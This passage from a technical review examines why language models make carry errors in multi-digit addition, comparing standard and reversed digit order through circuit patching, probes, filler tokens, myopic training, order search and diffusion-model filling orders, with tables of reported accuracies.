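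Across 200 such patches, the probability of the original hundreds digit (5 in the example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (6) rose by 48.8 points. The tens neurons therefore help determine whether the model adds a carry. About half the probability did not move, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

The intervention shows that the model uses digits from at least one column ahead, but it can't show whether the model also uses the ones digits, because in 347 + 482 the tens digits alone produce the carry into the hundreds. A better test would use two source sums whose tens digits add up to 9, such as 347 + 254 = 601 and 347 + 252 = 599. If the tens neurons encode only the tens column, patching from either sum should have the same effect. If patching from 347 + 254 pushes the hundreds digit up more strongly, these neurons also encode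 information from the ones column.

Wen and colleagues used probes to track the carry through the layers of newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They found almost no information about the answer digit in the early and middle layers. The accuracy of the probe for the incoming carry fluctuated in the intermediate layers, then settled and peaked at about the same stage as that of the digit probes. The models therefore represent the carry by the time they write the digit. But a probe for the carry can't show how the model computed it, because rounding down an estimate of the lower columns gives the same carry as adding them one by one.

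An experiment on 15 pairs of problems in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found no easily isolated carry signal, even though the model writes out the steps of its calculation. In 42.2% of cases, copying activations from a problem with the opposite carry favoured the digit that this carry would produce, but it never produced the complete predicted answer. With so few pairs, the result only suggests that the clean circuits found in small models may not exist in large ones.

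### When the answer is a single token

The best-known evidence for the different-algorithm reading does not involve digit order. Nikankin and colleagues studied two versions of Llama 3 and the older models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using only problems in which every operand and answer is a single token. Given the prompt 226 − 68 =, for example, the model outputs 158 in one step.

Patching one component at a time showed that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, a probe can read the answer accurately only from this last position, starting at layer 16. The circuit preserves 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

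About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough for high performance. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues compared the 3,200 most important neurons with simple rules, such as "the answer lies in this range". They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that most activate it overlapped enough with those the rule describes. By this standard, 91% of the neurons follow at least one rule. Some raise the scores of suitable answers directly, while others respond to only one operand and provide information for later layers.

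To test whether the rules matter, they removed all the neurons for one rule and compared the model's performance on problems that the rule covers with its performance on other problems. They found that the same kind of mechanism explains most of the model's behaviour early in training, so it does not seem to replace an earlier, more orderly method.

Simple rules can still combine to give exact answers. Anthropic traced an example in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For sums such as 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. The model can reach this answer without computing a carry as a separate step. Quirke and colleagues summarize the Claude findings as "bespoke" circuits that combine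 lookup tables with estimates of magnitude.

This is a different algorithm, but it doesn't explain errors under standard order. The 95 is a single token, so the model can use the last digit to correct its estimate before it writes anything. A model that writes one digit per token would have to work out the last digit before writing the first to do the same. The probes of Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 don't do this. In Llama-3, which writes the three digits as one token, the same probes read all of them accurately.

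Nikankin and colleagues also used only problems that the models solved correctly. The circuits they found explain how a model gets 158, but not how another model writes 302 instead of 402. To test whether the circuits also account for such errors, researchers would have to look for the same rules in a model that writes each digit separately, then check whether those rules fail on the sums it gets wrong.

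### No matching study of reversed addition

Nobody seems to have published a comparable circuit study of a model trained on reversed sums. The simpler algorithm that Lee and colleagues describe would be enough for such a model, but the model may learn a different one.

Other studies offer partial substitutes. The attention patterns in *Position Coupling* match a simple construction for reversed addition, but that model also had help aligning the digits. For multiplication, Bai and colleagues reverse-engineered a model that writes the lowest digit first, and *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) traces carries of up to 30 through another model's layers until they become answer digits. But multiplication differs too much from addition for these circuits to substitute for an adder's.

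A researcher could compare the two orders directly by training the same two-layer network on the same sums in each. After the reversed model has written the 2 and the 0 of 147 + 255 = 402, the researcher could replace the activations at the position of the 0 with those from a run in which that digit is 9. If the next digit changes to 3, the model reads the carry from the answer it has already written. If it stays 4, the model must be computing the carry from the operands, as it would have to in standard order. In that case, the reversed model would have learned much the same procedure as the standard-order model, differing mainly in when it uses the carry.

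## Experiments that change what the model can compute before it answers

Most comparisons of the two digit orders train one model on standard order and another on reversed order. A higher score for the reversed model doesn't show whether the carry-burden reading or the different-algorithm reading is correct. The two models come from separate training runs and learn different functions, since right after the equals sign the standard model has to produce the leading digit and the reversed model the ones digit. The reversed model also makes several more forward passes before it reaches the leading digit, and by then the lower digits are already in its context.

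Some experiments keep the digit order fixed, and sometimes the weights too, while changing something else. If the carry-burden reading is right, more room to compute before the first digit should help, especially on long carry chains. Changes to the training should matter more if the different-algorithm reading is right.

### Hiding the correct earlier digits

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a model on three-digit addition in standard order without showing it the correct earlier digits, which teacher forcing normally supplies. In their "teacherless" format, dollar signs replace the answer digits in the model's input, but the model must still predict those digits. At test time it also receives dollar signs instead of its own output. They trained a twelve-layer transformer from random weights in each of three formats: teacherless, ordinary standard order and reversed order.

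The teacherless model needed fewer samples to learn than the standard-order model, but slightly more than the reversed-order model. Bachmann and Nagarajan give these results only as learning curves, without accuracy figures.

The model learns standard order faster with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, which suggests that part of the difficulty of standard order comes from the training signal. A lack of computation before the first digit would not explain the difference, because the model predicts that digit from the same prompt, through the same number of layers, under both methods. Teacherless training also gives the model less help with the later digits.

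Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the leading digits give the model information about the later ones. When two random digits are added, the ones digit of the answer averages about 2.7 if the tens digit is 1 and 6 if it is 0. A model could lower its loss by learning this pattern instead of learning to add. They offer this only as one possible form of the shortcut.

The hint helps little once a model can add the digits in a column. Only two answer digits are then possible, depending on the incoming carry, and the digit to the left shows which is right only if the column sums to 9, which happens in one column in ten. The leak could still slow early learning, before the model uses the operands properly. Another possibility is that teacherless training gives more practice with carry chains, because the model has to resolve the chain for every digit in it. With teacher forcing, once the model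 has the top digit of the chain, it can infer each later carry from the digit to the left.

In Zhao and colleagues' four-operand experiments, the higher answer digits seemed to speed up learning in standard order. The number of operands may explain the difference from two-operand addition. Two digits alone usually determine the carry out of their column, so a higher answer digit provides little extra information. With four operands, a column is harder to add, and its digits alone determine the carry less often.

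The training signal can greatly affect accuracy on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. On a graph with two paths of length five, a small transformer with ordinary training found the right path 49.8% of the time, no better than choosing at random. The same model scored 99.9% with teacherless training, which hides the earlier tokens, and 99.7% when it wrote the path backwards. But with teacherless training it scored 0% on all the larger graphs, so this method does not reliably make a task easier to learn.

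### Filler before the answer

Filler tokens, also called pause tokens, are symbols such as dots that contain no information about the problem. A model that reads a row of dots between the question and the answer runs its layers at each of those positions. The dots allow more parallel computation, but each position still has the same number of layers. Filler therefore helps a model with too few layers to pass a carry along step by step only if the model can use a more parallel method.

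In theory, a transformer can use pause tokens to add two numbers. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, study transformers with a fixed number of layers, constant precision and a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length. They prove that without pause tokens these models can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, the class of fixed-depth circuits that includes two-number addition. With enough pause tokens, they can compute all of them. Feng and colleagues' construction for addition at constant precision needs no pause tokens, but its width grows with the square of the number of digits.

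Even when filler tokens could help, a transformer may not learn to use them. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers could learn parity with pause tokens and apparently could not without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), small Llama-style transformers failed without filler on 3SUM, a search for three numbers with a given sum, and reached 100% accuracy with it. But they learned to use the filler only with dense, specially designed supervision. *Think before you speak* (2023) found mostly small gains, and some losses, when pause tokens were added only in fine-tuning. If dots don't improve a model's accuracy on long sums, the model may not have learned to use them.

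More recent pretrained models do benefit from filler on some arithmetic. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) includes a task in which the model recalls a number and adds a two-digit number from the prompt. A DeepSeek model scored 54% when it answered at once and about 72% after 100 to 500 dots, counting tokens or letters. Scrambled filler raised the score by about ten points less. When the task was to recall two numbers and add them, 50 dots raised the DeepSeek model's score only from 21.1% to 24.1%. On the same task, 50 counting tokens raised the score of Kimi, another language model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question did not help, which fits with the model using the extra positions to work on the problem.

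These gains may come only from better recall of the numbers, so they do not show that filler helps with carries. To test that, researchers would have to give a model long sums in standard order, with and without filler, and vary the length of the carry chain. In earlier tests, meaningless symbols helped Lee and colleagues' models less than real scratchpad steps did, and extra tokens helped GPT-3.5 less than regrouping the digits did.

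### Working ahead while reading the prompt

Even without filler, a standard-order model can start computing carries before it reaches the equals sign. Quirke and colleagues' two-layer models classify columns while still processing the second operand. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ask how this kind of early computation arises.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" distinguishes two explanations for why a model's computation at one position is useful at later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because a later position will need it, even if it is useless for the current prediction. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps the current prediction, which happens to be useful later too.

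The difference shows up in the training signal. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at position i. The full gradient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j > i train the model to prepare information for later positions, which is called pre-caching. Wu and colleagues drop these terms in what they call myopic training, so each position learns only from its own loss. If the myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the task depends on pre-caching.

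They first tried this on an artificial task in which a two-layer model sometimes has to output the sum of ten sine values, each computed from an earlier input. Ordinary models computed each sine as its input arrived and reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, the gap was much smaller for GPT-2 (a loss of 3.40 for the myopic model and 3.28 for the ordinary one), although it grew with model size.

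Wu and colleagues also tested multiplication and found evidence that computation on filler tokens depends on pre-caching. They did not test addition, where the method could distinguish the two readings well. The operand digits in a random sum are unpredictable, so comparing columns while reading them would not improve a myopic model's next-token predictions. The model would have to resolve a whole carry chain in the pass that writes the leading digit. If the carry-burden reading is right, myopic training should therefore cause many more errors on long chains in standard order and do little harm in reversed order. If the model doesn't compute carries at all, the drop in accuracy should depend less on chain length.

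### Adding layers without changing the order

Adding a second layer to small standard-order models removed most of their errors on long carry chains. This supports the carry-burden explanation, but only for the shallowest models.

*The Confidence Shortcut* tests larger models that fill in the digits of an answer in any order. Going from two layers to six also tripled the width, so the model had 26 times as many parameters. With one training method, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 98.8% on sums with a carry chain of at least four columns, but fell from 90.8% to 73.0% on chains of at least 28 columns. The number of training examples and updates stayed the same, so the larger model may have learned a better rule for short chains without learning one that works at every length. Since depth and width changed together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. A study that varies only depth,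 in standard order and across a range of chain lengths, would be more informative, but none turned up.

### Searching for the easiest order

Researchers chose reversed order because they already knew how carries travel. In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) instead use a program to search for an order that is easy to learn. The program briefly trains a small transformer on a mixture of orders, keeps those with the lowest validation loss, rearranges blocks of positions within them, and repeats the process. A larger model then trains in full on the resulting order.

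For multiplication, the search found lowest digit first in some cases:

| Digits in the answer | Starting orders | Found reversed order | Accuracy with the order found | Accuracy in standard order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | random | yes | 100.0% | 72.9% |
| 12 | random | no | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| 20 | partly sorted | yes | 98.2% | 9.7% |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because ten digits can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The 20-digit search is weaker evidence because it started from orders that already kept many digits in sequence, and reversing a whole order is one of its built-in moves. Sato and colleagues explain that the reversed order no longer stands out in the short training runs when learning is hard even in that order.

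The carry-burden reading predicts that lowest digit first should win, while the different-algorithm reading doesn't predict a particular order. But an early drop in loss does not show which procedure a model ends up with. The search might also select a different order for other tasks. Sato and colleagues do not test addition, but in Zhao and colleagues' four-operand addition experiments, models converged faster in standard order, so a search based on early loss could well select that order.

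Their other tasks show that writing each value after the values it depends on is not always enough for the model to learn the task. In one system of four interacting variables, computed modulo 19, two orders that respected all the dependencies gave 100% accuracy, but two others that also respected them gave 0%. So training may not find a simple step-by-step calculation even when one exists.

### One set of weights, several orders

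Masked diffusion models allow the closest comparison, because a researcher can choose the order in which the model fills in the digits without changing its weights or the way the answer is written. Training hides random tokens of the answer and has the model predict them from the rest, so it learns to predict a digit from many combinations of visible digits. To answer a question, the model starts with all the answer positions hidden and fills them in over several passes.

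In *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, on sums of up to ten digits. The table gives the range of scores over four decoding settings. The edge cases include long carry chains, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, and sums that contain a zero.

| Filling order | All sums | Edge cases |
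|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 69–84% | 45–62.5% |
| Random | 75–87% | 75–80% |
| Right to left | 87–94% | 80–85% |
| Most confident digit first | 89–99% | 80–97.5% |

In every setting, right to left beat left to right by 8 to 18 points. Both used the same weights, so separate training runs can't explain the difference. The carry-burden reading predicts this result.

Zhang and colleagues explain it with an "easy-first" principle, under which a model should begin with the least uncertain tokens because early mistakes affect everything after them. Their bound on the total error uses the entropy of each token given the tokens already written. But in an addition problem, the operands determine every digit of the answer, so this entropy is zero in any order. The uncertainty that matters must come from the model's difficulty in computing the digit. They also trained small autoregressive models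 separately in each order and found that the gap almost disappeared once the models were nearly perfect.

*The Confidence Shortcut* reports a harder test in which LLaDA-8B Base, another version of this model, added 32-digit numbers with carry chains of a chosen length. Each score in the table comes from 200 sums.

| Filling order | Ordinary sums | Chain of 4 | Chain of 8 | Chain of 20 | Chain of 28 |
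|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident digit first | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Lowest digit first | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 95.0% | 87.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% |

All the columns in a chain share one carry, so a model that guesses this carry and then stays consistent would solve about half the sums. In random order, LLaDA does about that well on chains of eight or more. It seems unable to follow a long chain in one pass, but it makes almost no mistakes when the lower digits are visible.

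Generating the lowest digit first works better here than starting with the digit the model predicts with most confidence, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Number format may partly explain the difference. The 32-digit sums have a fixed length, but the shorter ones vary, so on those a model that starts from the right has to determine where the answer ends. Long carry chains are also more common in the second test.

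### Different errors from different training

*The Confidence Shortcut* also compares three ways of training a two-layer diffusion model on the same 20,000 sums. Random masking hides each digit with equal probability. PUMA reveals the correct digits in order of the model's confidence, so training resembles how the model will later answer. PAPL keeps random masks but gives more weight to digits the model already predicts well. The table shows accuracy on sums with a chain of at least 28 undecided columns. All three models solved at least 99.9% of ordinary sums.

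| Training | Most confident digit first | Lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL, weaker setting | 2.6% | 3.0% |

With PUMA, the model can do every column correctly but makes mistakes when it chooses the order itself, which fits the carry-burden reading. With PAPL, filling the lowest digit first hardly helps. The PAPL errors fit the different-algorithm reading better, because they remain even when the lower digits are available.

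The PUMA model's mistakes also show what it does when it can't determine the incoming carry. They occur at the column just above a chain, whose outgoing carry depends only on its own two digits. In 751 cases, the model filled in this column before any digit of the chain. Each time, it wrote the digit that would be correct if the incoming carry matched the outgoing one. This digit was right 441 times and wrong 310 times. The model trained with random masking made fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kind. For instance, it wrote 6 for a column with digits 5 and 1 although a carry arrived, and 5 for a column with digits 9 and 5 although none did.

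This rule depends on the digits of the column above the chain, unlike a coin flip or a rounded estimate of the lower columns. The same weights implement this incorrect rule when the chain is hidden and correct column addition when the lower digits are visible. An off-by-one error can therefore come from a different procedure even in a model that has also learned the correct one.

Two further tests with the PUMA model support this. In the first, the researchers hid one digit of a finished answer at a time and let the model revise the least probable one. Accuracy on the longest chains rose from 90.1% to 99.9%. In the second, they trained a linear probe to find digits whose incoming carry the model could determine from the column immediately to the right. When the probe chose the filling order, the model solved all 180 test sums, up from 141. The model's activations therefore contain information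 about which digits are ready to write that its confidence doesn't reliably reflect. Using the same kind of probe to choose the order made the models trained with random masking and PAPL less accurate.

During training, diffusion models predict digits given all combinations of higher and lower digits. An autoregressive model trained in standard order is never trained to predict a higher digit given the lower ones, so researchers can't simply run it in the other direction. For such models, the tests with filler, depth and myopic training remain more direct.

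### Predictions and results

"Not found" in the table means that no published result turned up, which does not rule out that someone has run the test.

| What changes | Carry-burden prediction | Different-algorithm prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier digits hidden during training, standard order | No gain | Gain, if the hints encourage a shortcut | Gain |
| Filler before a long sum | Gain on long chains | Little gain | Not found |
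| Two layers instead of one, standard order | Gain on long chains | Little gain | Gain on long chains |
| Further layers at the same width, addition | Gain on longer chains | Little gain | Not found |
| Myopic training, addition | Harm on long chains, mainly in standard order | No such pattern | Not found |
| Search for the easiest order, multiplication | Lowest digit first | No particular order | Lowest digit first in two of three answer lengths |
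| Search for the easiest order, addition | Lowest digit first | No particular order | Not found |
| Filling order, same weights | Lowest digit first removes errors | Little difference | Errors removed or reduced for LLaDA, random masking and PUMA; little difference for PAPL |
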